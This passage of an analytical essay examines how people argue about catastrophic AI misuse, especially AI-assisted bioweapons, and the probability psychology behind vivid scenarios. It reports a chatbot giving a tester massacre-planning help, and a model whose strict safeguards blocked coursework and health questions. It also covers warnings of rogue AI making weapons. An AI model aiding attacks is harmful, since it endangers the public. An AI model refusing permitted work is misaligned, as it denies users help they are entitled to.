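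The Times article opens with a striking scene in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test a chatbot, goes cold at his laptop as the program tells him how to plan a massacre. Further down, the article reports that most experts still think a major biological catastrophe is unlikely. The virologist Gustavo Palacios, one of the specialists the paper consulted, asked whether a "do-it-yourself person" could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together, but then said that AI in the hands of experienced actors did concern him. Anyone who quoted only one of these remarks would make him look like a sceptic or an alarmist, depending on which they chose.

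In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that when journalists privately ask AI leaders which AI risk worries them most, almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The question encourages people to name the largest harm rather than the most likely one, and Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said publicly that he worries most about biology because an attack could do enormous damage and would be hard to defend against, according to the Times. Both reasons concern damage. He would also need to address probability to show that biology is the harm-weighted case as well as the worst one.

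Readers can't tell how many leaders Axios asked, but the position is not a hollow man, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons the month before. The attacker in the Axios scenario is a state-backed group or a well-resourced individual, so a critic who replies that teenagers don't have laboratories has answered Smith but not these executives.

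### What the dismissals dismiss

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told policymakers not to let "science fiction" drive their decisions. In an interview described in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called two predictions "complete nonsense": that AI will end humanity, and that it will destroy half of American jobs. Real people have made both predictions, so they are not straw men. But neither is about misuse, and someone could agree with him on both and still expect AI to help a terrorist group. Huang also warned against restricting the technology because of scenarios that have not materialised, which would include an AI-assisted epidemic. As a general rule, this would forbid any precaution against a first catastrophe, and he gave no argument for applying it that widely.

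Donald Trump chose the same sort of target. On 14 September 2026 he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In another post, reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he described the hoax as the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. Read literally, "all other things bad" includes bioterrorism, a danger his own government was working on. A month earlier The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described federal efforts to use AI to speed up defences against pandemics and to deter biological warfare, in a government that had lost much of its expertise to cuts. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's reporting, described an administration rebuilding its biosecurity after dismantling a team of about 30. Trump also boasted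 in his September posts that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

In November Trump sounded milder. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided that regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. But Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, had already reported on 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, that he was not against some guardrails. His view of regulation seems to have changed less than his language did. His use of the word "hoax" was therefore weak evidence of what regulation he would accept, and even weaker evidence of what he thought about bioweapons, because his example was about robots.

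An anonymous biologist made a more careful case in June 2026 in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's newsletter. The biologist objected to rules based on an ability to turn "a vivid fantasy into tedious verbal argumentation" and wanted "actual empirical data and careful study". According to the biologist, Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, had launched with safeguards so strict that it blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. If a frightening story leads to restrictions like that, the people affected can reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

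Unlike many dismissals, the post names its opponent, Amodei, and quotes him at length. But the quoted passages contain no vivid fantasy. In them, he compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The biologist answers that comparison separately, arguing that technology mostly advances gradually, so governments will have time to respond to evidence as it comes in. This is a substantial argument about the risk claim, and it doesn't need the line about fantasy, which makes Amodei's essay sound more like Smith's than the quotations suggest.

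The problem Esvelt raised about silence makes the demand for data hard to meet. Anthropic tests its models on dangerous biology but does not publish the questions, and the biologist complained that outsiders can't judge whether the tests are good. The biologist instead examined a public Anthropic test of ordinary biological data analysis and within an hour found what looked like several errors, including a question about a human organ whose data came from mice. This is some evidence of carelessness, but it is weaker evidence about the secret tests, which other people may have written and checked, and no evidence about what terrorists can do. We would learn more by having trusted outsiders inspect the secret tests than from either side's guess about them.

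### Fearing the risk and rejecting the example

The most useful criticism of the lone-attacker example comes from Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Both think AI has made biological attack easier. They open *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) with Casagrande's test tubes, which they call a powerful message, and they welcome the attention that AI companies pay to pandemics. But they complain that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model".

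They object first that if everyone studies individuals, nobody studies states and organised groups closely enough. They also object to using the pandemic virus as a proxy for every other weapon. Making a chemical weapon, an explosive or a germ that doesn't spread from person to person involves different technical steps, so a model's performance on a virus test is weak evidence of whether it helps with the others. Some companies publish results for pandemics but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks, which could also kill many people.

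Someone who accepts the harm-weighted case could answer part of this by pointing out that, in the invented table of attacks, cutting the probability of class C, the ten-million-death attack, by 1% would save as many expected lives as eliminating class B. On those numbers, focusing on class C looks sensible. But if the estimate for C is a hundred times too high, a 1% cut in either class saves the same number of lives, and further effort is probably better spent on B, the neglected class, because nobody has yet done the easy work there. The case for rebalancing therefore gets stronger the less one trusts the estimate for class C.

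Hersman and Nelson have another argument that doesn't depend on that estimate. They suggest that a person who questions an AI about chemical weapons or explosives might be practising for a later attack with a germ. If they are right, a company that watches only for the worst case would miss an early warning of it. They give no example of this happening, but the idea could in principle be tested by checking what people who planned biological attacks had tried before. They propose that governments share classified intelligence about attackers while companies share data about suspicious users, since neither has both.

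A state can already hire scientists, so AI may add less to what it can do. That is a good reason for the field to concentrate on individuals, though Hersman and Nelson don't discuss it. Al Mauroni, who writes about defence against weapons of mass destruction, asks in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon when older agents would serve them well enough. The challenge is fair, but Palacios worries about experienced actors, which suggests that AI might help skilled people too.

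Mauroni quotes in full Hersman and Nelson's complaint that people think too much about loners, and he calls their article interesting. He nevertheless begins with "no end of articles" about disgruntled loners creating a pandemic in a garage with equipment from Amazon, without naming any of the articles. He then spends several paragraphs on whether his loner could manage it, and asks why such a person wouldn't buy a rifle instead. None of this answers Hersman and Nelson. His argument is stronger when he turns to groups and demands that somebody name one with such ambitions. Hersman and Nelson name no group, and they should have an answer. But he also scoffs at "apocalyptic death cults" as a fantasy, although one such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

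He concedes more than his tone implies. Drawing on Milton Leitenberg's older critique of bioterrorism estimates, he grants that an AI without safeguards could help with some stages of making a weapon, but says that other stages would remain big obstacles. Several of the worried specialists think something close to this. He ends with a joke that the real threat is SkyNet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The joke is harmless, but it replaces a person who misuses an AI with an AI that acts by itself, and many people seriously made the same substitution in September 2026.

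### Jacob Coxon and the missing human

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%.

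Neither man was talking mainly about misuse. PBS quotes Coxon's warning about "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and NDTV quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Coxon also described autonomous agents that produce biological weapons, according to i24NEWS's summary of his CNN interview. His example matches the stories about bioterrorists in weapon and scale, but it involves no human attacker.

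Press coverage helps explain why audiences mix the two claims. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) starts by separating humans who weaponise AI from humans who lose control of it, but a few lines later it combines the two by describing a rogue AI that develops weapons "for nefarious actors". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for both paths. Readers therefore can't work out from a single percentage for doom how much of the danger comes from terrorists. Someone who cites Hubinger's 10% in support of stricter controls on biological information is using a number from a different argument.

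The distinction matters because the best objections to each claim are different. In *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, replied to Coxon that engineering takes physical action as well as intelligence. He argued that robots can't supply that action today and that digital systems have only as much physical agency as people allow them. This is a serious objection to Coxon's claim that AI might do the killing itself, but it doesn't address warnings about misuse, in which a person does the physical work. Manheim's point that hardly anyone wants mass death counts heavily against Smith's example of the teenager, but not at all against Coxon's claim, because there the machine's goals are in dispute.

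Some objections to the idea of terrorists making bioweapons also apply to a rogue AI. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, answered the idea of a rogue AI that makes bioweapons by linking to a post on how hard such weapons are to make. The post was by David Bellamy, the virus design specialist whom Rodriques had cited. A biological limit of the kind Wilke describes would constrain an AI as well as a terrorist. The objection is much weaker if the obstacle is a lack of skill, because a superintelligence would by definition have more skill.

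"Sceptic" is a poor description of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the AI industry. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but he also said that AI poses many real risks. He defended Coxon against people who had lied about Coxon's career, and treated him as a credible witness to what staff at the two companies believe, though not to whether those beliefs are true. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he had offered human misuse as the realistic alternative to extinction. People might use AI to manipulate markets, somebody might blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate to nuclear war. Quoting Marcus on fantasies to dismiss misuse therefore misrepresents his view.

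The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a similar position. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but thinks that agents with hacking tools and no supervision could do a great deal of harm. He wants companies to stop building that kind of system.

Coxon had made it easier for Trump to talk about marching robots, although that image looks like pure caricature beside the other examples. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Having made that comparison, he can't complain much when opponents respond to the film.

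Coxon's critics mostly made the opposite complaint to Smith's critics. Forlini found his post vague, with no proof and no examples that a regulator could act on, and Cantrill objected that he mentioned bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "without further elaboration". Smith included a boy, a year and a broken heart, and critics attacked those details. A warning can therefore be criticized as either too vague or too detailed. Someone giving a warning can probably avoid both complaints by being specific about evidence, such as what a model did in a test, and inventing little plot.

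### Arguments from motive

Nearly everyone in these disputes has accused someone of self-interest. Chemjobber suspected AI companies of "publicity-via-alarmism". Huang said some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". When Hubinger backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took his post for a blunder or fear marketing. The Daily Wire (2026) ran its attack on "AI hysteria" under a headline about the few people who benefit from it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, went furthest. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop".

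People who dismiss the risk also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and it was allowed to resume some exports to China while its chief executive was on good terms with the White House. Stocks slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out, which matters to a president who points to a booming market. The anonymous biologist attacked Anthropic in a newsletter post sponsored by Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, and quoted two of Mechanize's essays as support.

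These accusations can't all be true. Huang suspects the labs of wanting regulation because it would help them, whereas Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. Perhaps a light licensing scheme would protect the big labs and a long pause would ruin them, so an accuser has to say which rule a company asked for and who would gain from it. Newport doesn't think money explains the labs' behaviour. He believes they could drop the dangerous agents with almost no loss of projected revenue, and guesses that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence drives them. Hersman and Nelson attribute the companies' safety commitments to a mixture of genuine concern and fear of legal liability.

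A speaker's motive is some evidence of how far to trust their word. Suppose there is an even chance that a speaker believes a given warning. A company that profits from alarm might issue it 80% of the time if it believed it and 40% of the time if it didn't, so hearing the warning should raise our confidence that it is sincere from 50% to about 67%. If an employee had to give up a fortune to speak, perhaps 20% of sincere people would do it and only 1% of insincere ones, so the same warning should raise our confidence to about 95%. Coxon reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which makes the marketing theory hard to apply to him.

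All this concerns sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon's sacrifice is poor evidence that his fear is justified, though it is good evidence that he is frightened. To judge whether such people are right, we need to know how good their judgement has been. Sharp points out that in 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a feeble model by present standards, too dangerous to release. One false alarm doesn't establish a track record, but it is the right kind of evidence, unlike Sharp's remark that "some people are just crazy".

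"Hoax" is a stronger accusation than error, because a hoax requires someone to know the story is false. Trump and Sacks would have to show that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, but Coxon's decision to give up shares suggests sincerity. Even if they proved that someone was lying, independent evidence from other people could still support the risk claim.

As with Smith's subscriptions, motive bears more on the choice of example. The pathogen scenario suits companies that keep their models closed because, as Axios points out, a lab can build safeguards into its own model, while anyone can strip them from an open one. Readers may reasonably ask whether a closed lab would be as keen to publicise a scenario in which its own product did the damage. On that question, Anthropic's statements in the Times article count neither strongly for nor strongly against it. Its chief executive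 calls biology his greatest worry, and one of its safety leaders, Alexandra Sanderford, responds to a specific alarming transcript by stressing the difference between plausible-sounding text and what an attacker would need. Both statements suit the company, though they may also be true.

### Counting instead of quoting

Quoted examples can't show how common straw men are in this debate. Huang, Trump and Mauroni get quoted because they are prominent or funny, and many less striking articles may have described the risk accurately. Even a random sample would need to be large. If six out of ten randomly chosen dismissals were straw men, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

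Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He suggests an "availability cascade", the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view counts reflect the public's mood, which had already turned against data centres, but aren't evidence of who was right or how fairly anyone answered.

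A systematic content analysis could settle more. Researchers would draw articles at random from a defined set of outlets and dates, and two people would separately code each one by attacker, weapon and type of claim. Their rate of agreement would show whether the categories work. Coding the straw men would take longest, because the coders would have to look up what the target of each reply had said. Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the field fixates on lone wolves would be easier to check. They give no figures, but a count of the attackers in companies' published safety tests would show whether they are right.

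## Why detail persuades while making a story less likely

Smith's supervirus story specifies the attacker's age, his grievance and the year. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely, because the same epidemic could be started by an older attacker, over another grievance or in a different year. Psychologists have studied this mismatch for half a century. Sceptics can cite their work as evidence that vivid scenarios fool people, while those who fear misuse can cite it as evidence that people overlook dangers nobody has described to them.

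The rule of probability behind this is very simple. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule. The ways events A and B can both happen are a subset of the ways A can happen, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the true probabilities or whether A and B are independent. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an AI-assisted epidemic by 2035 can't consistently give more than 2% to such an epidemic started by a teenager.

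### Linda and the forecasters

People break the rule easily. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a story more probable than the same story with less detail is called the conjunction fallacy.

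The researchers argued that people judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda, and that mentioning feminism improves the fit. When they dropped the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Their test of professional forecasters is closer to the misuse debate. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension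 alone, but the forecasters rated them more than three times as likely.

The invasion made the crisis believable by supplying a cause, and a motive can do the same for a crime. Researchers described a man under police investigation and had students rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above drug addiction. When the finding also said that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The researchers found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. Smith's broken heart is likely in itself, but it explains the act badly, since rejected boys seldom want everyone dead. This may be why so many readers laughed. A cult that expects the apocalypse would explain the act better, but such cults are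 much rarer than heartbroken teenagers.

Tversky and Kahneman saw value in scenarios, which can stretch the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### How much of the fallacy is a misunderstanding

The students' answer would have been reasonable if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered students a hypothetical $10 bet, 56% picked the bet that could never pay off unless the other one did too. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Physicians did worse on a medical version, ranking a patient's possible symptoms.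 On average, 91% of them rated a combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all the doctors asked about it said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms, so misreading is a poor explanation of their answers.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected more broadly that many of these biases can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The 1983 paper gives his argument considerable support. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did so, and the share fell to 11% when they also estimated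 how many of the men were over 55.

The two camps disagree about why this works. Counting people may make it obvious that one group contains the other, or it may remove an ambiguity, since "probable" in ordinary speech can also mean "plausible" or "fitting", and a feminist bank teller does fit Linda better. The second explanation does not easily account for the bets, where only the truth of the statements matters. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings, and that seems about right.

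The error is real, but it is unclear how often people make it outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, and they mention two other investigators, Wyer and Beyth-Marom, whose data also showed the error. But they point out that they designed their problems to produce it, so the 85% figure does not estimate how many newspaper readers a story about a supervirus will mislead.

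The forecasters' answers can also be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some may not have thought of Poland until the question mentioned it. If so, 0.47% was a sensible response to the reminder, and the other group's 0.14% was too low because they had overlooked a way for the crisis to start. A misuse story can inform people in the same way. But a listener who learns of a new route from the story should then consider misuse in general at least as likely as the story itself. Someone who thinks misuse by teenagers is more likely than misuse by anyone at all has made the error that the Linda problem illustrates.

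### Unpacking

Listing the ways in which something could happen also changes how likely it seems. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. According to the theory, people weigh the support for a hypothesis H, meaning the strength of the evidence they have in mind for it, against the support for the alternative A:

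judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Suppose that a listener's support for "someone will use AI to start an epidemic" is 1 and their support for "nobody will" is 9, so the judged probability is 10%. A speaker then unpacks the first hypothesis by mentioning states, cults and disgruntled scientists as possible culprits. The listener thinks of evidence they had overlooked, support for the hypothesis doubles to 2, and the judged probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although neither the world nor the event in question has changed. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which people gave a higher probability to death from homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to death from homicide, although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

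In unpacking, unlike in the conjunction fallacy, the two descriptions should get the same probability, and the higher answer may be the better one. However, an experiment in the same paper suggests that an odd example can lower the estimate. The participants, 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States, read a set of short descriptions. In one, Sarah is an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates tarantulas or some other types of pets, and a third group saw horses in place of tarantulas. All three questions are about the same event. The table gives the average answers across all the descriptions.

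| Wording | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example, such as tarantulas | 57.3% |
| Untypical example, such as horses | 44.6% |

Naming a typical example made almost no difference, but naming an untypical one lowered probability estimates by about 12 percentage points. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that when people judge by resemblance, they average the examples they hear instead of adding them up, so an untypical example lowers the overall estimate. The final analysis used only seven descriptions, a small base for a general law, but an earlier study that Hadjichristidis co-wrote found the same pattern with causes of death. People gave "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "a natural cause".

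Across six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) also found that unpacking an event often makes it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They explain this differently, arguing that a longer description takes more effort to process and that people treat the effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

If an audience finds the angry teenager atypical, "a teenager or somebody else could use AI to cause mass death" may sound less likely to them than "somebody could use AI to cause mass death". The original version of support theory did not allow for this.

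### Counting steps and routes

The psychology explains why people misjudge scenarios, but we can't use it to estimate how likely misuse is. For that, we need to distinguish the steps within one story from the number of different stories. The following example is invented and doesn't refer to any particular weapon.

Suppose an attack needs five steps to succeed. Given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, the chances of the successive steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The chance that the whole story comes true is

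0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

A sceptic can fairly call a story with those odds far-fetched. Now suppose there are fifty routes of the same size, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰ ≈ 3.0%.

Each of the fifty stories is far-fetched, but the risk claim is fifty times as likely as any one of them. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, the total probability falls to about 2.9%. To halve it, the critic would have to refute about twenty-five stories.

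The position changes if the routes share a step. Suppose that the step with a chance of 0.1 is the same for all fifty, so that it is either possible for every attacker or impossible for every attacker, and that the rest of each route is independent. The other four steps multiply to 0.006, and the total becomes

0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰] ≈ 2.6%.

This is hardly different from 3.0%, but the total now depends heavily on the shared step. It drops to zero if somebody shows that the step is impossible, and rises to about 26% if somebody shows that it is possible. An objection to a shared step can therefore lower the total far more than an objection to a single story. Wilke's trade-off between lethality and spread may concern such a step, at least for epidemics far deadlier than COVID.

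Many objections fall in between. A lack of laboratories, for example, may stop all amateurs but no governments. If forty of the fifty independent routes depend on amateurs, ruling out those forty leaves ten, with a total chance of about 0.6%. A critic who claims such a large reduction should say which ten routes are left.

### Multiplying too many doubts

Someone who has learned the conjunction rule may overuse it. Almost any event looks improbable if we split it into enough steps, give each step a modest chance and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error in *The multiple stage fallacy*. He is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, so he has an obvious interest in discrediting a method that produces low probabilities. But in *Conjunction Fallacy* he also criticised the opposite habit, using the forecasters' mistake to warn readers about futurists who add details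 to their predictions.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

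Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake in such arguments is to multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on success at the earlier stages. For example, there might be a 10% chance that AI turns out to be extremely useful to attackers. If it does, each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an 18% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives about 0.6%. The correct answer is about 7.4%, more than twelve times as high, because success at the first step is evidence that AI is extremely useful, which raises the probability of success at the later steps.

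He describes two further mistakes. People forget that the same outcome may be possible without all the listed stages. They also prefer middling probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% will end up with at most about 11% after ten steps, even for something almost certain.

One of the people he criticised was Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty stages to estimate his chance of being revived if his body were frozen after death. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman points out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said, and that he knew of only one route to revival with a serious chance. He had wanted a favourable answer. He admits that it is very hard to imagine properly how the world would look after several surprising successes. But he thinks two examples are too few to condemn the method, and notes that businesses routinely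 multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many website visitors will buy something.

Kaufman is right that multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy* likewise accepts that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable, and faults the 50% that Silver gave to the final stages. But a business knows from thousands of visits how many people get through each step, and nobody has such data for catastrophic misuse. If each of the five guesses in the example above were half the true value, the chance of the single route would be 32 times as high, or about 1.9%. If each were double the true value, it would be about 0.002%. A sceptic who reports 0.06% should also report that range.

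People who fear misuse can make the reverse mistake. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum user TFD points out that adding up the chances of many routes, each slightly exaggerated, can make anything look likely. If the true chance of each of the fifty independent routes is 0.06% and a worried person puts it at 0.6%, the total rises from 3.0% to about 26%. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum explicitly and usually just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that it could come true in many ways. Esvelt's "shots on goal" argument has this form, and without a rough number for each shot it shows only that the total is larger than any one part.

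### Availability and probability neglect

Both kinds of arithmetic assume that people are trying to work out a probability, but people often take a short cut. One short cut is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by asking students how many seven-letter words of a certain form they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words whose sixth letter is "n". Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but "ing" words are much easier to think of.

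By the same reasoning, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, a study of how people estimate the frequency of different causes of death, predicted that they would overestimate dramatic causes that get a lot of publicity and underestimate the "quiet killers". Catastrophic AI misuse is dramatic but has no examples to remember, so availability would lead people to underrate it until they hear a gripping story, and perhaps to overrate it afterwards.

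The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they concentrate on how bad it is and largely stop asking how likely it is. This differs from availability, which leads people to misjudge the probability. Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome.

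| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid roughly what the odds justified when money was at stake, but for the shock, a chance 99 times as high raised the payment by less than half. The shocks were imaginary, though, and Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, average payments rose by 173% if the description was plain and by 81% if it was gruesome, both far less than in proportion to the risk. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase for the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

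People have trouble telling small probabilities apart even when they aren't frightened. In one study that Sunstein cites, people offered to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. The invented table in the first section gives two estimates of the probability of an attack that kills ten million people. One is a hundred times the other, but an audience may react to both in much the same way.

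Neglect can also make people too calm. Sunstein reports that people tend to treat risks as either real or non-existent. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. He therefore advises governments that want the public to take a genuine danger seriously to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he similarly says that reminders of things going wrong can cure neglect, though he also warns about overreaction. If the danger is as large as Smith thinks, this advice supports his wish to make sceptics "properly scared". But the advice doesn't help anyone find out whether the danger is that large, and it works just as well for an exaggerated one.

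### Clarke's case for thinking about the possible

In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Clarke (2005) thinks people should pay more attention to disasters that are improbable but possible, contrary to the usual worry about irrational fear. He recommends what he calls possibilistic thinking, in which people don't concentrate so hard on probabilities that they forget the possibilities. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke* he gives the example of air passengers, who know that a crash is very unlikely and also know what would happen to them in one from thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both.

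Some of his examples support him less than he suggests. He compares worst-case thinking to life insurance, which people sensibly buy although they probably won't die today. But insurers base their prices on probability, and a customer who ignored it couldn't tell whether a policy was fairly priced. He also cites Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, shortly after he had finished a book that outlined such a disaster. By his own account, engineers and social scientists had predicted it, so the officials who failed to prepare were ignoring a known probability as much as a possibility.

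Clarke's argument is stronger where nobody has a usable probability. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* argues that large disasters are too rare to give us a meaningful distribution of events, and proposes highlighting consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". Sunstein partly agrees, allowing that people who can't assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case.

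Catastrophic misuse seems to be somewhere between the two conditions. Nobody has a record of past cases to count, but people can still give reasons for thinking one route more likely than another. Being possible isn't such a reason, because the angry teenager, a state laboratory and many sillier stories are all possible. Clarke's book discusses how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. The steps-and-routes example suggests that a scenario is worth studying, even at a probability of 0.06%, if it contains a step that many other routes share, because what we learn about that step applies to all of them.

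### Where the predictions conflict

These ideas are often lumped together as reasons why scary stories work. Applied to a far-fetched AI example, they lead to different expectations.

| Idea | Likely effect of the example |
|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | People overrate the story itself, provided its details fit together |
| Support theory (1994) | Misuse in general seems likelier, or no less likely |
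| Later work on unpacking | Misuse in general can seem less likely if the example is untypical or hard to take in |
| Availability | Misuse seems likelier once the story comes easily to mind |
| Probability neglect | People worry more and want more done, whether or not their estimates change |
| Clarke's possibilism | People think about consequences and prepare, with little danger of panic |

A bad example may hurt the cause it illustrates, although a simple version of availability implies that even a silly story helps by bringing the danger to mind. Hadjichristidis and colleagues have some evidence against that implication. They had some students memorise a list of words that included the untypical examples, such as "horses", before answering the question with no example in it. These students' average answer was 55.0%, close to the 56.2% of students who had seen no list. The untypical example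 lowered estimates only when it was part of the question. If the same is true of AI misuse, Smith harms his cause more by building his argument on the teenager than by mentioning the teenager in passing. But the experiment didn't measure fear, and judging a child's taste in pets is very different from judging a catastrophe.

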